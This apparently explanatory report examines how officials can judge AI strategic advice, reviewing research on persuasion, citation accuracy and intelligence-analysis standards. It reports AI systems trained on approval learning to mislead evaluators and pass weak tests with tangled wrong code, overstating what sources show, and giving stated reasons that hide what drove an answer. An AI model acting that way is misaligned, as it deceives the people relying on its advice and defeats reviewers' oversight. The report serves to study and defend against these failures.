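A minister who receives a strategy memo often has to accept or reject its advice without anything like the logs an auditor can check at a bank. Such readers tend to judge the memo by whether it is fluent, confident and in line with what they already think. Fluency and confidence are some evidence that a human author knows the subject, since people usually find it easier to write clearly about what they know. They are much weaker evidence when the author is an AI system that can write fluently and confidently about anything.

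### How approval can rise while accuracy does not

Readers' reactions also affect what AI systems learn to write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, a second model called the reward model scores the system's answers. The reward model has learned to predict people's ratings and can pick up the raters' weaknesses too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

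A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to persuade can be. Suppose an AI adviser is right 60% of the time, and readers approve 80% of its correct memos and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 64% of its memos overall. If training makes the wrong memos more convincing, so that readers approve 70% of them, overall approval rises to 76% with no change in accuracy. The share of approved memos that are wrong rises from 25% to 37%.

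The developer could also have reached 76% approval by making the adviser right 90% of the time, but that is probably much harder than making wrong memos sound better. The worse readers are at telling good memos from bad ones, the less approval rises with accuracy. If they approved both kinds equally often, it wouldn't rise at all.

Competition adds to the problem. Clients who can't check advice will tend to stay with the adviser they like, so a company whose product often flags uncertainty may lose them to one whose product never does. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies were using crowdsourced ratings, such as votes on a website where people compare two models' answers, to train and advertise their products. This can all happen even if nobody at the company means to mislead clients.

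### An early experiment and its flaws

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and its supporting argument, or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

Training raised evaluators' approval by 6 and 9 percentage points in two versions of the question-answering task and by 14 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. On the programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. They accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%, although they spent slightly longer on each one. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so in training the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest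 tests for each problem. The model learned to write tangled programs, and some of the wrong ones passed every test the evaluators tried.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward plausible arguments but could not check answers against the text. With full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, training in one version of the task raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

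The software had also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment or the human evaluations, so the rise from 31.3% to 45.7% may be real, but it is weak evidence about the effects of properly run training.

The flawed version of the experiment may be closer to how people judge strategic advice, because those who rate a memo seldom have anything like the full passage to compare it with. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has already had this effect in commercial systems that companies optimised for users' feedback.

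### Trust in an adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn from experience to discount a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and stated how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change each answer afterwards.

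In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI model told to argue for a particular answer. Its answers in the first four conversations were all correct, all wrong or, in some groups, evenly mixed. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

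| Fifth question | Feedback | AI right in the first four | AI wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the adviser did not significantly change whether they followed it, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Feedback made people more cautious, but on questions they were unsure about, most still followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times.

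In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one, yet followed its advice just as readily. People who said they knew more about a subject did not seem any harder to persuade, although those who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade.

Being right helped the AI mainly with participants who were already confident. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones when participants were 90% confident, but only about one point when they were 50% confident, and people usually ask for advice when they are unsure.

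### More claims, less accuracy

In the fourth experiment, AI advisers won agreement 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, but the humans were ordinary participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who picked the political issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI still moved people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale.

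The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. These limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether readers felt that the other side had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

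*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, in which making AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models just told to persuade. But under this instruction, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

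The same researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The effect is small, but it is more direct evidence that selecting for persuasion can reduce accuracy than the programming experiment provided. Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more convincing, so falsehood itself did not seem to persuade, and the errors are probably a side effect of making more claims.

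People can rate misleading advice more highly than accurate advice. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could persuade people in either direction. Those it had tried to talk into a theory rated it as more informative, and trusted AI more, than those it had tried to talk out of one. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theories, so suppliers can reduce the problem.

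### How far this applies to officials

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The effect was probably small because exposure was limited, since a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also argues that the effects measured in studies have not appeared in the real world.

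That is good evidence against the fear that a slanted chatbot will quietly change a country's politics. It is less reassuring about commissioned advice, because an official who asks for a memo has chosen to read the whole argument, which is more like the single open conversation. In the experiments with debaters and other human experts, the AI's persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a minister may sign an order within a week of reading the memo.

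None of these experiments tested officials taking strategic advice, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. The experiments used quiz questions with known answers, conspiracy theories or political opinions, and the participants had little at stake. Officials have more time, colleagues who may disagree and careers that a bad decision could damage, all of which might make them harder to mislead. But they rarely get the prompt feedback that made the students more cautious.

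### Signs that approval has replaced checking

An organisation can look for warning signs in its own records. One is having satisfaction scores for every memo but no list of errors that reviewers found. Another is that reviewers almost never reject anything, even on subjects where the adviser's forecasts have done badly. A third is that memos have grown longer while review time has stayed the same, which probably means reviewers are checking a smaller share of the claims.

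Two quick tests can add to this. The first is to ask the AI the same question twice, saying once that the minister favours licensing large AI models and once that the minister opposes it. If the recommendation changes to suit the minister, the minister's agreement with it is no evidence that it is right. The second is to have someone rewrite an approved memo in plainer language, keeping every claim and probability, and give it to different reviewers. If they rate it much lower than the first reviewers did, the first reviewers were probably responding to the style.

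### Remedies aimed at the reader

A warning is the simplest of several measures that may help readers judge AI advice, but the evidence for it is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before a conversation helps. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably make it less persuasive, and their belief in a conspiracy theory still fell by about 9 points. If the warning had worked, their belief in the theory would have fallen less, so general distrust of AI advice is not always an improvement.

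Readers can also record their own judgment, and how sure they are of it, before opening the memo. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did this, and the AI still persuaded many of them to abandon correct answers. The experiments had no comparison group that skipped this step, so recording a judgment first may have helped a little. The record is probably more useful later. After 50 decisions, an office can see how often advice changed someone's mind and, where the outcome is known, whether the change was for the better.

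In a blind comparison, reviewers judge two memos without knowing who or what wrote them. This removes prejudice about the source but not the effect of a persuasive style. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they still accepted more wrong answers from the trained version. A better comparison would give both memos the same format and the same limits on length and number of claims. The best evidence for this is indirect, from the finding that AI lost its lead over the debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. A limit on claims also saves checking time, since 12 claims take about a third as long to check as 37.

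Some evidence supports assigning a person or another AI system to argue the opposing case. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the effect of an AI's arguments for a conspiracy theory. But the researchers knew which side was right, and a minister usually doesn't. Since AI can argue people out of true beliefs as well as false ones, a skilful opponent might persuade the minister to reject good advice. The opposing case is safest when it identifies specific claims that someone can check.

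Planted errors can supply some of the feedback that strategic advice lacks. A colleague puts several known errors into a memo, such as a wrong figure or a missing alternative, and reveals them after the reviewer has finished. The evidence for this is indirect. When Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random, 21% of people with feedback followed an always-wrong adviser on a question they had confidently answered correctly, compared with 48% without it. That feedback showed people the adviser's mistakes, whereas planted errors show reviewers what they missed, so the effect on trust may differ.

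Planted errors also give a rough estimate of the reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who finds 3 out of 10 has an estimated rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Finding 12 out of 40, spread over several memos, would narrow the interval to between 17% and 47%. The colleague has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the memo reaches anyone who might act on it.

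## Auditing the sources, assumptions and reasoning of strategic advice

Readers who can't rely on their impression of a memo can check its parts separately. This kind of audit can find false claims, hidden assumptions and weak inferences, but it can't show that the advice was the best available.

In an invented example, an AI memo recommends suspending a real US export rule for a year. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the bureau that runs US export controls, describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by using chips remotely in other countries.

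### Listing the claims and marking the important ones

The auditor starts by writing out the memo's claims:

1. The United States leads the world in advanced computing.
2. BIS can suspend a rule for a year, as it did with another export rule in November 2025.
3. The rule would cost American companies $4 billion in lost business in its first year.
4. A year's delay would give Chinese AI developers extra computing power, and the harm to US security would be worth $2.5 billion.
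5. BIS could use the year to write a narrower rule.

The next step is to mark the claims that the conclusion depends on, which Dewar calls "load-bearing" in *Assumption-Based Planning*. A claim is load-bearing if the plan would change significantly were the claim false, according to The Lateral Lens' summary, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. Claims 2, 3 and 4 are load-bearing, and together they imply that BIS can delay the rule and that doing so is worth $1.5 billion. Claim 1 is background, and claim 5 would be an added benefit. This step saves a lot of checking, because a real memo might have 40 citations, most of them for background.

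### Checking the sources

The source for claim 2 takes a few minutes to check. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) confirms that the bureau suspended the earlier rule for a year. It also extends the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. The source therefore supports the claim but is also a reason to doubt that a one-year delay would end on time. The notice gives two different publication dates for the original rule, 20 and 30 September 2025, so a claim can match an official source and still be wrong.

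Research reports written by AI often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked. For the 11 leading models, more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them.

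More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant.

These figures probably overstate how many claims were false. An AI judge scored the claims and marked uncertain cases as unsupported. The method also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims had support on a different page cited in the same answer. But a client who has to search for the right page loses much of the benefit of citations.

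Invented links are easier to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten models from 2024 and 2025 had probably never existed. When three models had a link checker, the share of addresses confirmed as dead fell below 1%.

Newer models still overstate what their sources show. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) looked for conclusions stronger than the evidence in a report's own sources. On one of four benchmarks, an AI judge found material overstatement in 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions, about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. A human reviewer agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags, so the true rates may be lower.

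One cause of overstated conclusions is that the models seldom open the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Supplying the documents or giving the instruction alone helped much less, so a client should ask for both.

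Errors are also more common when a system combines several documents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced mistakes through three open-source research systems, in which some AI agents gather material and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages extracted from a single page were wrong, but 70.8% of the sampled sentences in notes combining several pages had a mistake. Giving the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes raised the share of claims with supporting citations from 64.5% to 69.7%.

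The study attributes 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the final-report errors were claims that the responsible agent's inputs did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. The tracing starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake it finds, so the 84.7% may include cases where an earlier agent also made an error.

An auditor should check every claim that the advice depends on, starting with those that draw on several sources, and sample the rest. If a sample of 30 citations contains no errors, the true error rate could still be near 10%, by the 3/*n* rule.

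Better records would make this work easier. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research systems record which passages support each claim and how. They would score a system on the share of its claims that a reader can trace to a source, the share of its citations that support their claims, the share of conflicts between sources that it discloses, and the time an expert needs to check a claim. The proposal is untested. The score for disclosing conflicts would be especially useful for strategic advice, because a reader who checks citations one by one can easily miss a disagreement between sources that the report doesn't disclose.

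### Hidden assumptions and weak inferences

The memo also relies on unstated assumptions. An auditor can find some of them by imagining how the advice could be bad even if claims 2, 3 and 4 were all true. For example, Chinese companies might use the year to sign long contracts that BIS later has to exempt. The advice therefore depends on the assumption that the harm ends when the suspension does.

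It also assumes that BIS would suspend only the part of the rule about remote access. Morrison Foerster explains that the same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. Suspending the whole rule would also remove that licence requirement.

The auditor can test the inferences by looking for the three patterns that Singha Roy and colleagues found most often: combining findings that nobody has studied together, extending a result beyond the cases it came from, and treating an open question as settled. For instance, if the $4 billion in claim 3 came from a survey of three large cloud companies, it might not apply to smaller ones.

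The evidence should also measure what the conclusion is about. Rasheed and colleagues describe an automated research system that was meant to reduce the computation needed for training. Its method raised accuracy but required more computation, and its paper still claimed "improved training efficiency". In the memo, lost business is similarly a poor measure of the country's loss if companies can sell the same computing power to someone else.

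The argument now depends on five premises, three stated and two hidden. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The advice could still be right if a premise is false, since there could be other good reasons for a delay. But a client who wants 90% confidence in the whole argument needs about 98% confidence in each premise, if the premises are independent.

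### Reversing the key assumptions

The auditor then reverses each key assumption and recalculates the result. The figures in the table are invented.

| Assumption | Reversed version | Net benefit of delay | Does the advice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the memo's assumptions | None reversed | $1.5 billion | – |
| Companies lose $4 billion of business | They find other customers and lose only $1 billion | −$1.5 billion | Yes |
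| The harm ends with the suspension | Long contracts double the harm | −$1 billion | Yes |
| BIS suspends only the remote-access part | Suspending the whole rule saves another $1 billion of business but adds $3 billion of harm | −$0.5 billion | Yes |
| The delay lasts a year | It lasts 14 months, and the loss and the harm grow in proportion | $1.75 billion | No |

The advice depends much more on whether American companies can find other customers than on the overrun that the source check revealed, which does not matter by itself. Further research would therefore help most if it examined whether those customers exist.

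Changing one assumption at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Delay would still be worth $0.5 billion if the lost business were 25% lower than the memo's figure, or $0.25 billion if the harm were 50% higher. If both were true, delay would cost $0.75 billion.

If the government accepts the advice anyway, it can choose what Dewar calls "signposts", events that would show an assumption is failing. A rush of long contracts in the first three months would be one.

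### What the text leaves out

Suppose BIS could instead keep the rule and exempt low-risk customers, which would save $3 billion of business and cause $0.5 billion of harm. This would be worth a net $2.5 billion, $1 billion more than the delay. An auditor who read only the memo could find every sentence true and every inference valid without learning of this option. Omitted evidence is just as hard to detect. Singha Roy and colleagues use an AI "skeptic" to search for evidence against each claim in a report, but it searches only the documents that the report cites.

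The best way to catch omissions in a memo is for someone to list the options and search for evidence before reading it. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that evaluators testing AI on foreign-policy work often cannot verify the outcome of its advice in advance, so they should divide the work into smaller tasks. For a list of policy options, they could check whether each is legal and whether the list omits any of the main trade-offs or ways to avoid escalation. They could also compare the AI's work with that of the officials who now do the job.

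Few researchers have tested AI on such tasks. In a search of 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, Pozniak and Sania found only 12 relevant papers, seven of which studied games such as *Diplomacy*. The search mostly covered titles and abstracts, and governments may hold classified evaluations, so the true number is probably higher.

### Why a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones

If a client asks an AI system why it recommends a delay, the answer may not describe what produced the recommendation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. The models usually chose that answer and gave reasons for it, but almost never mentioned the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when models trained to reason step by step relied on a hint, they mentioned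 it less than 20% of the time. A sentence about the minister's preferences could likewise influence a memo without appearing in its stated reasons.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that stated reasoning tends to be more reliable when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model often needs it for a long calculation, but the need is less clear for a policy memo, since a model may be able to produce a recommendation first and arguments for it afterwards.

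*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent, describes a way to test whether a model's stated reasons drove its answer. The tester changes the factor that the model called decisive and sees whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the AI says that the lost business was decisive, the client can ask again with the loss set at $1 billion. If the AI still recommends a delay and offers new reasons, something else probably drove the recommendation.

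An auditor can check an argument wherever it came from, so a hidden influence doesn't make the argument wrong. But the client might reject that influence if they knew about it, and it could affect the next memo too.

### Asking the question again

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal unstable advice even when nobody knows the right answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. Each scenario had several versions, and each model answered every version five times with the options in random order.

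On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear recommendations by up to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The country being advised had a larger effect, with models choosing a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and about 10% of the time for the United States.

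Some of these differences may be justified, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Consistency isn't a sign of good advice, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Jensen and colleagues also reran some questions with "none of the above" added as an option. The arms control questions had originally let models choose only whether or not to cooperate. Models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers to these questions, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

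For the export memo, a client could give the model the options of delay, immediate enforcement, exemptions and "none of the above" in random order, then vary the wording and the model. Five identical answers would be weak evidence of stability, because they are compatible with up to a 45% chance of a different answer next time. Twenty identical answers would lower that limit to about 14%.

Agreement between advisers may not last as a situation develops. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with business students in simulated crises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. All the models chose more severe actions in the second round, yet they mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation. An auditor should therefore compare the recommended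 actions as well as the explanations.

### Using a second AI as an auditor

A second AI can do much of this auditing, but how much it helps depends on the setup. Rasheed and colleagues warn that AI reviewers often see the same evidence as the writer, so they can confirm that a report is consistent without noticing that its evidence is bad. A reviewer of the export memo should therefore do its own search for evidence.

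In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser assigned to defend one answer brought no improvement. The gain is encouraging, but judges chose between only two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time.

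Results were mixed when weaker AI models acted as judges. In one setup, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. Groups of AI judges did not do significantly better, even with more judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when a second AI is worth using as a critic. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

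Strategic advice often fails the second condition because the judge cannot check the critic's objection. An official can look up whether the rule also covers chips sent to Malaysia. But if the critic puts the harm from a delay at $5 billion instead of $2.5 billion, a longer debate may only show which AI argues better. Two models may also share a mistaken belief about Chinese companies.

A client will usually get more from one critique than from a long debate. The critic should support each objection by citing a passage, showing a calculation or naming a missing option, so that a person can check it. The client can test the critic by planting errors in an old memo, for example by removing an important option.

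## What intelligence agencies learned about judging assessments

Intelligence analysis is the closest human precedent for AI strategic advice. Governments have long relied on its assessments without being able to test them. Decision-makers ask an intelligence service to observe and interpret things they can't see for themselves, such as another government's private deliberations. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, calls this delegation. A mistake can contribute to a war, but key evidence is often secret or missing, and it may take years to find out what happened.

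A good warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an agency correctly gives each of ten planned attacks an 80% chance of happening if nobody intervenes. Eight would have happened, but the government stops four of them. Only 40% of the planned attacks take place, so the agency looks badly overconfident.

### From the Iraq estimate to written standards

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded the following March, and within a year it was clear that the stockpiles did not exist. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) describes how this error and the failure to prevent the 9/11 attacks led to a 2004 law. The law created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the agencies, and called for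 written standards and an ombuds to protect the integrity of analysis.

The standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI first issued in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards. The last column of the table is a rough judgment of what a reviewer would need in order to check each one.

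| Standard | What a report must do | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods | The sources |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of events, the analyst's confidence and the causes of doubt | The text and sources, plus outcomes to test the probabilities |
| 3. Evidence and judgment | Separate information from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong | The text and the sources |
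| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations and outcomes | Enough knowledge to notice a missing one |
| 5. Relevance | Address the client's concerns and the implications for them | The client's view |
| 6. Argument | Put the main message first, reason clearly and acknowledge contrary information | The text and the sources |
| 7. Consistency | Explain how its judgments compare with earlier ones | The earlier reports |
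| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments possible, including difficult ones | The outcomes |
| 9. Visuals | Use charts, maps or tables where they help | The text |

The first, third, fourth and sixth standards are much the same as the checks in the claim-by-claim audit of the export memo. Curlee and Feinberg think that the directive improved analysis only modestly and that its ideas differ little from those that Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession, published in 1949.

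The standards can show that a judgment is too confident even if nobody can find out whether it is true. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) applied them to the judgment that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this judgment, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". The review agreed with the NSA, because the judgment relied heavily on one secret report and the assessment explored no alternatives. The assessment also left out credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent. The review still found much of the tradecraft robust and the overall assessment defensible.

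### Whether reviewers agree with one another

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci 2018) identifies three assumptions behind Directive 203: reviewers can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

An experiment at the University of Melbourne tested the first assumption. Fifteen raters scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using ODNI's scoring guide without the standard on consistency with earlier reports. The raters had research degrees or were studying for them, and had marked essays but not intelligence reports. They practised on sample reports until they seemed to agree on how to use the guide.

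The raters still disagreed a lot. A single rater's score had a reliability of 0.37, which means that only about 37% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the reports. Reliability rose to 0.50 when two raters' scores were averaged, 0.61 with three raters, and 0.90 with all 15. Real reports are probably harder to score, because these problems came with all the information needed to solve them.

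Removing a bad question, the standard on visuals, raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about the same as six raters achieved with the full guide.

The raters complained that the guide rewarded box-ticking. A report could gain marks for putting evidence and assumptions under separate headings, even if it separated them badly, and one rater said that a report could score highly without answering the question. An AI system that had learned to score well on the guide could easily produce such reports. The guide's accuracy item would not expose them, because it measured whether a report stated its judgments clearly and without conditions.

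### Whether good reasoning leads to accurate judgments

A report's conclusions may be wrong even if several reviewers agree that it is well reasoned. The Melbourne experiment did not compare scores with accuracy, so it did not test Marcoci's third assumption.

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a structured method developed by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. Analysts using it list the possible explanations, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just trained in the method with others from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Adjusting the analysts' estimates to obey the rules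 of probability and then averaging them cut the error by about 60%.

The method might not help, partly because "consistent" and "inconsistent" are crude categories. Suppose an army moves field hospitals to a border before 90% of invasions but only 10% of exercises. The move is consistent with both, so an analyst might treat it as uninformative, even though it should multiply the odds of an invasion by nine.

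This was one test on an artificial task, and the method may work better in a long investigation. It also leaves a record that a reviewer can check for missing explanations. But a client shouldn't assume an AI memo is more accurate just because it includes such a table.

### Scoring 1,514 Canadian forecasts

Agencies can measure accuracy directly by checking analysts' judgments against what happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* for 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. They examined the analysts' reports from March 2005 to December 2011, which contained 3,881 judgments.

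| Judgments | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that did not depend on a condition | 2,315 |
| Of these, forecasts precise enough to have a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Of these, forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts in the final analysis | 1,514 |

They could therefore score only 39% of the judgments. About a quarter of all judgments explained past or current events, and another 15% were conditional, such as forecasts of what would happen if a leader fell. Some forecasts used words like "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into a number. Others had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely. The remaining 48 exclusions were either forecasts made by teams or cases with incomplete data.

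The finished reports expressed probabilities in words, but internal versions also gave a number from 0 to 10, such as 1 for "very unlikely" and 9 for "almost certain". Two experts from outside the division then determined whether the forecast events had happened, and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both examined.

The analysts' forecasts were very accurate. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better). Someone who gave the events' overall frequency as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' forecasts were also well calibrated, typically differing from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points.

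Most of the remaining calibration error came from underconfidence, which was greater on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of it by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, which reduced the typical gap to about 5 points. They chose this correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones.

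The scores don't show that these analysts were better than the superforecasters or AI systems discussed earlier, because the questions were different. Analysts chose what to predict, and some of their forecasts may have been easy, such as a forecast that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. Mandel and Barnes did not compare the analysts with a simple rule that assumed no change. The low score is still good evidence that experts can make useful forecasts about strategic questions, at least up to about a year ahead.

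A follow-up also found high accuracy and underconfidence, whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers themselves. But *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that the forecasts lost much of their accuracy if readers interpreted the verbal terms for themselves.

Kent had noticed this problem decades earlier. In 1951, an estimate from his office described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". He later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

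Directive 203 reduces the confusion by defining seven probability ranges, but they are wide. "Likely" means 55% to 80%. If an analyst correctly gives an event an 80% chance and the reader takes "likely" to mean 55%, the reader's expected Brier score is worse by 0.0625, almost as much as the Canadian analysts' average score. The lowest range is 1% to 5%, so the same words can describe a 1% risk of disaster and a 3% risk.

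### The dispute over 19 retracted reports

An agency with written standards still has to decide who should apply them. On 20 February 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 reports from the past decade. According to the CIA (2026), the reports had fallen short of its tradecraft standards and had not been independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them in a review of hundreds of reports, and the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, led an internal review that reached the same conclusion.

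The CIA released redacted versions of three of the reports. One was about women's role in white extremist movements, another about pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and the third about contraceptive shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic.

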